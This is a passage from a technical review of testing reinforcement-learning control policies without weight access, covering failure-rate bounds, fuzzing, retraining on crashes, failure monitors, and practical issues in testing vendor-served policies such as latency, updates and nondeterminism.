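Here δ is the accepted risk of error, which is 0.1 for 90% confidence. For a limit of 5%, the formula gives ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 = 44.9, so 45 episodes without a failure are enough. For a limit of 0.1%, it gives ln 0.1 / ln 0.999 = 2,301.4, so the tester needs 2,302.

| Limit on the failure rate | Episodes without a failure | Time for the walker | Time in CARLA |
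|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 4 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 1% | 230 | 22 seconds | 1.2 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4 minutes | 12 hours |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 37 minutes | 5 days |

The times assume the speed of random testing in Kang and colleagues' experiments. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many episodes, and the number needed for 90% confidence is about 2.3 divided by the limit. Researchers usually allow twelve hours for fuzzing, which is just enough to support a limit of 0.1% in CARLA if the driver never fails.

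The 90% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular policy's failure rate is below 5%. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has slightly less than a 10% chance of passing all 45 test episodes by luck.

### Samples that contain failures

Most policies fail at least once in a large sample. Santhosh and colleagues handle this with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Suppose k of N episodes fail. The upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

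$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j} p^j (1-p)^{N-j} = \delta.$$

With k = 0, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, as before. With k = 1 and N = 77, a failure rate of 5% would produce no failures with probability 0.019 and exactly one with probability 0.078. The total of 0.097 is just under 0.1, so 77 episodes with one failure still support a limit of 5%. With 76 episodes the total is 0.101, which is too high.

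Santhosh and colleagues calculated the smallest samples that support a 5% limit at 90% confidence:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

A policy whose true failure rate is close to the limit therefore needs a much larger sample than one that almost never fails.

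The tester has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose they plan 45 episodes, see one failure, and decide to continue to 77 because the table's second row allows one failure in 77. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 9.9% to 14.5%, so the result no longer has 90% confidence.

Santhosh and colleagues reject a more familiar formula, which adds a margin based on the normal distribution to the observed failure rate, because it is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, and a good policy's failure rate is near 0%. After ten episodes without a failure, for example, the observed rate and the margin are both zero, which would imply that the policy never fails.

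Testing under several conditions needs a further correction, because each extra condition adds another chance of a wrong result. In one of Santhosh and colleagues' driving tasks, a policy failed in 4.60% of 10,000 episodes without added noise. They also tested it under eight noise settings, so they divided the 10% risk of error by nine. This raised the upper bound on the failure rate to 5.10%, above the 5% limit, so the policy did not pass. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed.

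The definition of failure can matter even more than the statistics. Another policy in the same task reached its goal in all 10,000 episodes but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of them. If only unfinished tasks counted as failures, the bound on its failure rate would be 0.04%.

These calculations require independent episodes from the chosen distribution, D, so they can't include the tests that a fuzzer selects. They can include the random episodes that supply its first seeds, as long as the tester draws them from D and records every result. For example, Kang and colleagues' 1,000 random walker terrains would give an upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate at 90% confidence. A tester can therefore estimate the failure rate from the sampling phase without running extra episodes, and spend the remaining time on the search.

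### The missing comparison with white-box search

None of these studies compares black-box and white-box search on the same policy with the same budget, so they don't measure how much testers lose when the weights are closed. They compare the fuzzers only with random testing, each other and reduced versions of themselves. These comparisons measure how much guidance helps when no tool has access to the weights. In the CureFuzz paper, He and colleagues left out STARLA, which uses action scores and training data, partly because they consider that it needs the model's internal logic. That choice is reasonable for a comparison of black-box tools, but it means the results don't show how much the extra access would help.

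An experiment to measure the value of access to the policy network's internals would compare random testing, a search guided by reward, and the same search with the policy's gradients added. It would keep the policy, simulator, crash definition and number of hours the same for all three. Any difference between the last two would be the value of that access.

The choice of policy would matter too. Kang and colleagues' agents fail from 1.1% to 7.2% of random starts, so random testing finds plenty of crashes and access to the weights can add little. If the walker failed from one terrain in a million, twelve hours of random testing would have only about a 36% chance of finding any failure. At the same failure rate in CARLA, the chance would be about 0.2%. The lowest known failure rate in these studies is the lunar lander's, at 0.5%, and black-box guidance did no better than chance there.

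## Using the failures without access to the weights

A list of crashes has three practical uses. A developer can retrain the policy on them. An operator can use them to build a monitor that warns of danger while the policy is running, or can keep the policy out of conditions in which it fails. These uses need different kinds of access:

| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Changing the weights, usually with the training code and some of the original training data |
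| Warnings based on activations | Reading the network's activations at every step in operation |
| Warnings based on action scores | Reading the network's score for every action at every step |
| Warnings based on behaviour | Recording observations and actions |
| Restricting use | Running tests and deciding where the policy operates |

### Retraining on discovered failures

Pang and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu networks by fine-tuning, which means training them further from their existing weights. They took 13,600 frames from crashes that MDPFuzz had found and labelled them by hand with the actions that would have avoided the collision. They added the same number of frames from random episodes. MDPFuzz found 139 crashes in twelve hours before the repair and 29 after it, a drop of 79%. The average reward over 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

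He and colleagues followed the same procedure with CureFuzz's crashes. CureFuzz then found 55 crashes in the repaired networks, 73% fewer than before.

Labelling by hand is feasible when the network chooses among five advisories. Writing down the right four motor speeds for a walker that is losing its balance would be much harder, so Kang and colleagues let the walker policy learn from rewards instead. They split the crashes into single steps, which show what went wrong but not what the policy should have done. They mixed 10,000 of these with 90,000 steps from the agent's original training data. Each crash step had ten times the sampling weight of a normal step, so crash steps made up about 53% of the examples drawn.

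Kang and colleagues repaired the walker policy separately with each method's crashes, then ran all the methods on each repaired policy for another twelve hours. The table shows how the number of crashes changed, with the method that searched for them at the top of each column:

| Crashes used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Quality-diversity | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −51.2% | −7.9% |
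| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −59.3% | −9.1% |
| Quality-diversity | +15.1% | +30.7% | −41.5% | −19.5% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | +2.9% | −14.1% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | −57.7% | −13.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −79.5% | −11.9% |

(The table omits two fuzzers as judges. CureFuzz found 785 to 804 crashes after every repair, compared with 804 before, probably because it runs out of seeds. SeqDivFuzz found only 75 to 105, which is too few to show much.)

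Retraining on crashes from quality-diversity search cut the number of crashes that the same search found by 41.5%. Kang and colleagues highlight this as the largest gain, because no other fuzzer's count fell by as much after retraining on its own crashes. But random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in the same repaired policy. The 41.5% drop is also weak evidence of the value of those particular crashes for retraining, since crashes from four other methods reduced the quality-diversity count by more.

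The CureFuzz repair did worst under random testing, which found 6,502 crashes, up from 4,399. Only the SeqDivFuzz repair reduced the count for every method. The paper's text gives that repair's smallest improvement as 17.5%, but the table includes one of 2.0%, measured with CureFuzz. Kang and colleagues attribute the reductions across all methods to the variety of SeqDivFuzz's crashes. They may be right, but they report no spread across runs for these results, so some of the differences could be chance.

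### Why a different fuzzer has to check the repair

A fuzzer rerun with the same seeds and guidance mostly searches the region that supplied the retraining examples, so it is likely to report an improvement even if the policy has become worse elsewhere. Retraining can easily cause such a decline because the policy uses the same weights in every situation. The crash count can also fall because the retrained policy earns different rewards, which no longer lead the search to the remaining crashes.

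In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) saw failures move in this way in Super Mario Bros. They retrained agents on examples of safe play near the places where tests had failed. A fuzzer generated these examples by varying a successful run, so nobody had to label actions by hand. On level 3, the first repair nearly eliminated test failures, but the agents still earned little reward because they failed at a point that no test covered. On level 4, the first repair fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, and overall safety fell.

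A second round of repair solved most of the problems on levels 3 and 4. Another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training did not make the level 3 agent safer and could make the level 4 agent less safe.

Kang and colleagues also tested each repaired walker on 1,000 random terrains held out from retraining. The original policy failed on 1.6% of them, and the repaired policies failed on 1.3% to 2.6%. Regressions, where the repaired policy failed but the original had succeeded, made up 0.9% to 2.0% of the terrains.

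Retraining changed which terrains the policy failed on. The policy retrained on MDPFuzz crashes fixed 12 of the original 16 failures but introduced nine new ones, leaving 13. Retraining on random testing's crashes fixed ten and introduced 20. Even the difference between ten and 20 could be chance in a sample of this size, so the test doesn't show that any of the repairs made the walker safer on ordinary terrain.

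The twelve-hour random tests cover far more terrains, but Kang and colleagues report the total number of crashes after each repair without the number of episodes. A better check would count failures per episode on new random starts and rerun starts where the old policy succeeded.

Developers can limit regressions by including successful behaviour in the retraining data. A drone policy that learns only from repairs can start making unnecessary turns in the rest of the flight. *AeroRSI* (2026), a method for training drones to follow navigation instructions, addresses this by adding states from successful flights and training the policy to keep its current actions there. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a method for robots, draws equally from the original demonstrations and corrective examples.

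Kang and colleagues' mixture had a similar balance but still produced regressions. One reason may be that their crash steps show failed actions, while RoboCoEvo's corrective examples show how to recover.

### Warning of a crash during operation

#### Reading activations

Pang and colleagues noticed that crashes produced different neuron activation patterns from normal runs, so they built a detector that groups activations into clusters. It treats a new state as abnormal if its activations lie too far from the normal clusters. They used 6,000 sets of activations, half of them abnormal, and kept 20% for testing.

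The detector's area under the curve was above 0.78 for every model. This measure is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal state a higher danger score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. The detector needs the policy's activations the whole time the policy is running, so it can't monitor a sealed policy unless the vendor returns them or runs the detector itself.

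#### Reading observations and actions

Kang and colleagues trained a monitor on the walker's observations and actions alone. Each example covered 25 consecutive steps, and 30% of the 3,000 examples came from crashes. The monitor classified 93% to 100% of examples correctly, including when its training and test crashes came from different fuzzers. It raised false alarms on at most 5.16% of normal examples, and usually on less than 1%.

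This doesn't show that behaviour is a better signal than activations, because the two studies use different measures and one classifies single states while the other classifies sequences. The accuracy figure also probably makes the monitor look better than it is, mainly because the crash examples come from the last 25 steps before the crash. The walker's simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so these examples cover the final half-second, when the walker may already be falling. By the time the monitor has seen all 25 steps, there is no time left to prevent the crash.

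The normal examples came from random points in successful runs, so most of them probably show steady walking. It is easier to tell a fall from steady walking than to tell which stumbles will end in a fall.

High accuracy can also hide many missed crashes. A monitor that never gave a warning would be right 70% of the time on this data. The lowest accuracy, 93.17%, came from a monitor trained on random testing's crashes and tested on CureFuzz's. It raised false alarms on only 0.24% of normal examples, so nearly all its errors were missed crashes. If 30% of the test examples were crashes, it missed about

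$$\frac{6.83\% - 0.7 \times 0.24\%}{30\%} \approx 22\%$$

of them.

In operation, crashes would be much rarer. Suppose the walker runs 10,000 episodes and fails in 1.6% of them, or 160. A successful 300-step episode contains 12 separate 25-step windows. If the false-alarm rate is 0.24% per window and the windows are treated as independent, about 2.8% of successful episodes would trigger an alarm. Those roughly 280 false alarms would outnumber the 160 real crashes.

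#### Monitoring whole episodes

A more realistic test runs the monitor at every step and records how early it gives a warning. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, did this with a monitor that predicts failure in the same way as STARLA, from the action scores seen so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure passes 50%. The results for 1,000 random episodes of each task were:

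| Task | Failures predicted | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| MountainCar | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

The monitor worked very well on the two simple tasks. In highway driving it missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half its alarms were false. The highway alarms came with only about three steps left, which Zolfagharian and colleagues describe as about 45% of the episode.

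An operator can trade warning time for fewer false alarms by waiting until the lower end of the interval passes 50%. In Cart-Pole, this removed all 11 false alarms and shortened the average warning time by about 21 steps.

Zolfagharian and colleagues call the monitor black-box, but, like STARLA, it needs the action scores. It also works only with a limited set of actions, so it couldn't monitor the walker, whose motor speeds are continuous.

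The monitor in *FMMDP* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which uses sequences of states and actions, detected every failure across six environments. It gave its warning 19 steps in advance on average, with an average false-positive rate of 2.4%. These results are better evidence for behaviour-based monitoring than Kang and colleagues' accuracy figure, because they include the time available to respond. Nineteen steps would be almost two seconds for a driver that makes ten decisions a second, but less than 0.4 seconds for the walker.

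### What remains possible with a sealed policy

A tester who can't change or inspect the policy can still build a behaviour-based monitor, as long as they can record its observations and actions. The crashes from fuzzing provide training examples, but the tester should evaluate the monitor on a set of complete episodes with a realistic failure rate.

The operator also needs a safe response to an alarm. A car may have time to brake or hand control to a person, while a walker about to hit the ground may have no useful option. Zolfagharian and colleagues let each episode continue after the alarm to record how it ended. Their results show how well the monitor predicts failures, but not how many an intervention would prevent.

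An operator who controls the connection between the policy and the environment can also replace a dangerous action before it takes effect. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, presents LEGIBLE, a tool that could help find rules for doing this. It extracts rules that describe a policy's decisions, generalises them using knowledge of the task, and enforces them to see which improve performance. For example, a driving policy might brake for cars that cut in from the left but not from the right. A rule that covers both sides could correct this without changing the weights. Such a rule can also cause new failures, so it needs the same checks as a retrained policy.

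Restricting where the policy operates requires no access to the network either, only test runs and control over its use.

Retraining is possible only if the vendor agrees. The tester could send the vendor crashes from one fuzzer and keep those from another to check the new version. There is little evidence on how well this would work with a sealed policy. Santhosh and colleagues describe using test findings to improve a vendor's policy as future work.

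## Testing an agent that a vendor serves

A customer who buys a control policy may only be able to query it on the vendor's server. He et al. present Delta as suitable for such proprietary agents and third-party services, but none of the fuzzing experiments described so far used a remote service. The closest study, CORE-RL, published in October 2026, samples episodes at random instead of searching for failures.

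### An acceptance test for a bought policy

Santhosh and colleagues expect learned policies to take over transmission power and beamforming, as well as antenna tilt, in future mobile networks. Operators buy equipment from several vendors, and governments increasingly want proof that the combined network is safe.

A policy that did well in its vendor's simulator can do badly in the operator's network because the two environments differ. The vendor may also have trained the policy on a reward that omits some of the operator's goals, or ignored safety limits to make its performance look better.

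Separate measures of success and safety can both mislead. A policy that ends every episode immediately never breaks a safety limit, and one that always reaches its goal may break the limit every time. CORE-RL therefore counts an episode τ as a failure if either thing goes wrong:

$$F(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if the goal is missed or} \quad \sum_t c_t > d,$$

where c_t is the safety cost at step t and d is the budget that the client allows for a whole episode. A policy passes if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%.

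Santhosh and colleagues applied this test to 12 policies. They used three simulated tasks: a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit, and a car and a simpler "point" robot that must reach goals while avoiding hazards. In each task they used four training algorithms, PPO and TRPO plus a "Lagrangian" version of each that penalises safety costs during training. Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes without noise, with a budget of 100. These six show the range of results:

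| Policy | Goal missed | Budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Car, PPO-Lagrangian | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | 14.49% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Point, TRPO | 0% | 12.28% | 12.28% | 13.05% | Fail |
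| Point, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

Only the two policies marked as passing met the limit. The first ant would have passed a test of task success alone, and the first car would have passed a test of safety alone.

The verdict depends on the budget as much as on the policy. Santhosh and colleagues trained the Lagrangian policies with a cost limit of 25 but tested them with a budget of 100. Under small bounded disturbances, the ant that passed had an average upper bound of 3.2% with the budget of 100. The bound rose to 38% with a budget of 50 and to 80% with a budget of 25. A client should therefore fix the budget before seeing any results, because a budget chosen afterwards can produce almost any verdict.

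#### Noise and delay

CORE-RL repeats the test with noise added to the observations, the actions or both. This needs no access to the policy, because the client can alter the observations before sending them and the actions after receiving them. The noise settings under which a policy still passes form its operational design domain, Santhosh and colleagues' term for the conditions in which the client can use it.

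Observation noise caused by far the most failures. With Gaussian noise scaled to 5% of the signal's range, the ant that had passed failed in 13% of episodes when the noise was added to its actions and in 92% when it was added to its observations. The observation test is harsh, since the reading for a joint with a range of 100 degrees would typically be off by about five degrees at every step.

The combined measure is useful because a client who counted only safety violations would have concluded that the same noise made the ant safe. Without noise, the ant trained with PPO exceeded its safety budget in 97.5% of episodes. With noise on its observations, it never exceeded the budget, because it could rarely complete the task, and its rate of missed goals rose from 16% to 86%.

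Verdicts are unstable near the 5% limit. The car with a 4.60% failure rate passed when Gaussian noise was added to its actions, with a failure rate of 4.44% and an upper bound of 4.93%. The noise probably didn't reduce failures, because the standard error with 10,000 episodes is about 0.2 percentage points, too large to distinguish the two rates.

The car's results with delayed actions contradict the paper's text, which describes the policy as unreliable under delay. According to the tables, when no noise was added to its actions, the car passed with delays of one, two and five steps and failed only with no delay. A five-step delay did cut its average reward by about a fifth, so the car seems to have become less effective but not less safe.

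#### Why the reward bounds say little

Santhosh and colleagues also compute a lower bound on each policy's average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\mu \geq \hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here μ is the true average, μ̂ is the average over N episodes, δ is the accepted risk of error, and a and b are the lowest and highest rewards an episode could earn. The formula depends only on this possible range, not on how much the rewards actually vary.

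For the car with 4.60% failures, the observed average reward was 23.35 and the lower bound was −276.64. The gap of 300 implies an assumed range of about 20,000, because the square-root term in the bound is 0.015 when N is 10,000 and the 10% risk is divided among nine noise settings. A bound that low is useless for a policy that earns about 23. The same gap matters little for the ant that passed, which had an average of 2,863 and a bound of 2,563.

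Running more episodes is a poor way to shrink the gap, because cutting it from 300 to 3 would take 100 million episodes, 10,000 times as many. The existing 10,000 episodes would give a gap of 3 if the client could show that an episode's reward always lies within a range of 200.

#### Vendors in name only

Santhosh and colleagues trained all 12 policies themselves, one for each combination of task and algorithm, and ran them on their own computers, but treated them as if a vendor had supplied them. This shows that the calculations work with actions alone. The study did not test what happens when a real company controls the server, charges for calls or updates the policy halfway through a test.

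### How many calls a fuzzer makes

The policy has to choose an action at every step, so one episode can take hundreds of calls. In the twelve-hour experiments by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz ran 359,301 walker tests of up to 300 steps and 1,909 CARLA tests of up to 200. If every episode ran to its limit, the load would be

$$\frac{359{,}301 \times 300}{43{,}200\ \text{s}} \approx 2{,}500 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1{,}909 \times 200}{43{,}200\ \text{s}} \approx 9$$

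calls a second. These are upper limits for the tests counted, because a walker that falls early stops making calls. Any sensitivity episodes left out of the count would add to them.

#### Latency

The calls within an episode have to wait for each other, because the simulator can't compute the next observation until it has the action. An episode of H steps therefore takes

$$H\,(e + L),$$

where e is the time for one step with the policy running locally and L is the extra round trip to the server. From the speed of random testing, e is roughly 0.3 milliseconds for the walker and 91 for CARLA. One episode at a time, twelve hours would allow:

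| Round trip per call | Walker episodes | CARLA episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 444,764 | 2,377 |
| 1 ms | 109,000 | 2,350 |
| 20 ms | 7,100 | 1,950 |
| 100 ms | 1,400 | 1,130 |

For the walker, even a fast connection is the bottleneck, and a 20-millisecond round trip cuts the number of episodes the tester can run by more than 98%. In CARLA, the simulator is the bottleneck until the round trip reaches about 90 milliseconds.

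Running episodes in parallel recovers most of the loss. To make 2,500 calls a second with a 20-millisecond round trip, the tester needs 50 episodes in progress at once (2,500 × 0.02). The fuzzer then has to choose 50 seeds before it sees the results of any of them, which should matter little in a campaign of this size. But sending 50 requests at once may lengthen the server's queue. *PhyAI* (2026), which describes software for running robot policies, lists queueing as one part of a request's delay, along with sensing, transfer and inference.

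Some policies also return several actions per call. *XPolicyLab* (2026) provides a common interface for 42 robot policies, many of which predict a "chunk" of future actions. The client decides how many to execute before calling the policy again. Executing ten at a time instead of one would cut the number of calls by 90%, but the robot would then react to new observations only once every ten steps, so the tester should use the same number as the deployed system.

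#### Rate limits and price

Running episodes in parallel doesn't raise a vendor's limit on calls per second. At 100 calls a second, a tester could run 14,400 full-length walker episodes in twelve hours, about 4% of MDPFuzz's total, and CARLA testing would not slow down. At five calls a second, CARLA testing would drop to 1,080 episodes in the same time.

If a vendor charged a hundredth of a cent per call, the walker campaign would cost up to about $10,800 and the CARLA campaign about $38. MDPFuzz used roughly 9,000 calls for each unique walker crash and 1,300 for each CARLA crash, so the walker would cost more to test through a paid interface, even though its simulator takes less compute to run.

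A price per call also changes which fuzzer a tester should choose. On the walker, it favours quality-diversity search over random testing, because quality-diversity search had the highest share of tests that ended in a crash.

Estimating the failure rate costs far less than fuzzing. The 45 failure-free episodes that support a 5% upper limit on that rate take at most 13,500 calls to the walker agent, or $1.35 at the same price. CORE-RL's full procedure, which runs 10,000 episodes at each of nine noise settings, would take up to 27 million calls on a 300-step task.

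#### Delay that the simulator hides

A simulator normally waits for the action, so network delay slows the test without affecting the policy. A physical robot, however, keeps moving while it waits. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) identifies latency as a basic constraint on running robot control in the cloud at 10 to 50 commands a second. At 50 commands a second, a 100-millisecond delay means each action responds to a situation five steps old.

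The effect of network delay depends on the task. *RoboArena* (2025), which compares robot policies on real hardware, runs all its policies on remote servers and reports that the added delay is negligible for objects that stay still.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a robot arm had to put a toy bear in a box. The researchers ran part of the model on a separate machine and added artificial delay, with ten trials per setting. A comparison method called VLASH succeeded in all ten trials without added delay, six with 400 milliseconds and none with one second. When the target moved during the reach, it succeeded in nine, three and zero trials at those same delays. With a one-second delay, the paper's own method succeeded in eight trials, or seven when the target moved.

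Engineers can hide some of the delay by requesting actions early. In a robot experiment in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot executes 15 commands a second and requests its next actions two steps before the current ones run out. This gives the server about 133 milliseconds to respond, but the new actions are based on an observation that is two steps old by the time the robot starts them.

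A tester can reproduce these effects by measuring the real service's delay and delaying each action in the simulator by the equivalent number of steps. Otherwise, the fuzzer tests a faster system than the one the customer will use.

### When the policy changes during the test

CureFuzz assumes that the policy stays fixed while the fuzzer runs, as He and colleagues state. A policy in a local file meets this assumption automatically, but a vendor can update a served policy at any time. After an update during the run, the fuzzer would choose seeds using scores from an earlier policy. The measured failure rate could also be wrong for both versions. If half the episodes ran on a version that fails 4% of the time and half on one that fails 8%, the measured rate would be about 6%.

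Most of the evidence that this happens comes from language-model services. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several incidents from 2025. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. In three incidents on X, rogue employees or faulty updates altered the standing instructions of the chatbot Grok. None of these changes was a planned new version, so a version number alone might not have revealed them.

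#### Replaying old observations

For a control policy, the simplest check is to record the actions for a fixed set of observations and send the same observations again every hour. If an update changes the action for a fraction f of such observations, n of them will reveal it with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

With f at 1%, 300 observations give a 95% chance of detection. That is no more than the calls in one walker episode.

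Testers can make fewer calls if they choose observations well. To detect changes to a language model, Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which its two most likely next words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can change which word it outputs. They find these prompts by sending each of many random inputs three times and keeping the inputs whose answers vary. Their method needs only the model's output and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods with the same access. They tried it on 131 services from 34 providers.

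The equivalent in MountainCar is a position where the policy is about to switch from pushing left to pushing right. A tester who knows one position on each side of the switch point can repeatedly test the midpoint, and 20 calls locate the switch point to within a millionth of the original distance. An update to the policy will probably move the switch point. The walker doesn't require this search, because almost any change to the weights should slightly alter its four motor speeds.

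*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) presents an identity test for reinforcement-learning agents. The test adds a pattern to the observations that makes the original policy and its modified copies choose the same actions, while independently trained policies choose different ones. In the paper's experiments, it recognised every stolen copy and flagged no independent policy. But because the test is designed to match modified copies too, a match shows that two policies share an origin but does not show whether the vendor has changed the policy. The owner of the original policy also has to create the pattern.

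#### Substitution on some requests

A vendor could also send some or all requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a study of language-model gateways, calls this substitution when it affects every request and dilution when it affects a fraction of them.

Dilution is hard to detect in language models because honest providers also use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that adjusts for these differences, then counts the answers that the advertised model would still be very unlikely to give. With 200 requests costing less than $0.16, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% dilution in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three, it had no chance of detecting an older model of the same size. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits on each of 26 honest services.

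This test requires the weights of the advertised model. *KBF* (2026) does not need them because it compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one. Buyers of a private control policy have neither the weights nor an official service, so they have to compare the policy with their own earlier recordings. They can detect whether it has changed since the first day of testing, but not whether the vendor supplied the wrong policy from the start.

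Dilution would affect a control policy differently. If each call has a 10% chance of being answered by a substitute, the chance that a 300-step episode uses only the advertised policy is 0.9³⁰⁰, or practically zero, so nearly every episode would test a mixture. If the server instead chooses once per episode, nine in ten episodes would use only the advertised policy, and the tester should spread the replayed observations over many separate sessions.

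### When the same observation returns different actions

Delta assumes a deterministic policy, but a server can return different outputs even if nobody has changed the model. One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result:

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.$$

Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of the additions often depends on the size of the batch, and therefore on how busy the server is. Some large models also send different inputs through different parts of the network, and one customer's request can affect which parts another's uses. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that outputs can differ considerably between batch sizes and types of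 processor, even when the model always picks its most likely word.

All this evidence comes from language models with billions of parameters. A walker policy with 690,000 parameters is small enough to run one request at a time on an ordinary processor, so its vendor can avoid the problem cheaply, but vendors of the large models that now control some robots probably can't.

Small differences could still matter to a fuzzer. A change in the last digit of a motor speed is harmless in itself, but it can grow over an episode because the walker's simulator computes 300 steps in a row and its forces change abruptly whenever a foot lands. The same start, if it is close to failure, might lead to a fall on one run and a successful crossing on the next. The tester can measure this variation by sending one observation 100 times at different hours, then repeating a few whole episodes. If the results vary,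 the tester has to repeat runs as they would in a random environment. They also have to allow a small tolerance when comparing the policy's replies to replayed observations, or they will mistake rounding for a new version.

Vendors used to have a good reason not to offer exact repeatability, because it slowed their servers. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reports that calculations whose results don't depend on the batch are substantially slower, with one operation taking up to seven times as long. *Detent* (November 2026) achieves the same repeatability at close to normal speed by fixing the choices that the server would otherwise base on the batch. If that holds for robot policies, a customer can reasonably ask for exact repeatability.

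### Memory and filters behind the interface

Some policies remember earlier observations, so the action depends on a hidden memory m as well as the latest observation:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t).$$

Every fuzzed episode then has to begin with an empty memory. XPolicyLab's interface has a reset command for this. If a vendor's interface lacks one, a crash may depend on the previous episode, in which case the tester can't reproduce it from the recorded start.

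Network errors can cause the same trouble. If a reply gets lost and the tester's program resends the observation, a policy with memory would process it twice and might act as if the robot had stopped moving. XPolicyLab gives each request its own identifier and returns the stored answer if the request arrives again. It also abandons the trial if the server restarts, because the policy's memory is gone. A fuzzer that makes 100 million calls will encounter both lost replies and restarts, and without such precautions it would report some of them as policy failures.

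Testers can check whether an agent has memory by sending it the same observation after two different histories. Different actions suggest that it does, provided that repeated calls with identical histories return the same action.

The server or the client may also alter the action after the policy chooses it. In the robot experiment with early requests, for example, the software limits every command to between −1 and 1 and converts the gripper command to either open or closed. Such filters are not a problem if the deployed product has them too, because the customer depends on the whole system. They invalidate the test if the vendor's test server has a safety filter that the product lacks, or the reverse.

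Mismatched input formats also cause errors. XPolicyLab mentions camera names, the order of colour channels and the scale of gripper commands as conventions that differ between systems without warning. A policy that receives red and blue swapped may drive badly, and the fuzzer will find thousands of crashes caused by the swap rather than by a flaw in the policy. To catch such mismatches, a tester should first reproduce a few of the vendor's own successful episodes.

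### When only the action comes back

Without action scores, a tester can't run STARLA or its monitor, but MDPFuzz and CureFuzz lose nothing.

Language-model services give a rough idea of how useful scores are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that the scores for a single output word can reveal a change as small as one step of further training, but only some services return these scores. Chauvin and colleagues later reached comparable accuracy from outputs alone by choosing their inputs carefully, so testers who lack scores mainly need more preparation to detect changes.

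The same may be true of part of STARLA's guidance, which favours moments when the policy scores its top actions almost equally. A tester can find these moments without seeing the scores by slightly altering an observation and checking whether the action changes. This takes a handful of extra calls per step in MountainCar, where an observation is just two numbers, but camera images can be altered in far too many ways to try them all. The tester also needs permission to send observations that the simulator did not produce.

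### The vendor can see the tests

Every call sends the vendor an observation, and a fuzzer's traffic is easy to recognise because it consists of thousands of short episodes, with many slight variations on the same start. A dishonest vendor could therefore treat the tester differently from ordinary customers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises this possibility for language models, where a provider that notices unusual test queries could send them to the genuine model and all other queries to a cheaper one.

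Even an honest vendor can spoil later results by retraining on the logged test episodes, which may make the next version look better than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends environments where the audited company can neither observe nor influence the tests, partly to prevent "teaching to the test". It mentions car emissions and medical devices as fields where regulators run their own tests.

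A tester who has to use the vendor's server can draw new random starts for every round. The vendor can't prepare for starts that don't exist yet, so logs of earlier rounds don't undermine a failure-rate estimate if the tester draws enough new starts. But the vendor can prepare for known crashes once it has seen them, so each one then becomes less useful as a check.

The logs also reveal information about the customer's business. A telecoms operator's observations would show where its network is busy, and a warehouse robot's camera images would show the inside of the warehouse. Using a simulated network or building reduces this disclosure, but a realistic simulation still resembles the original.

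### Contract terms

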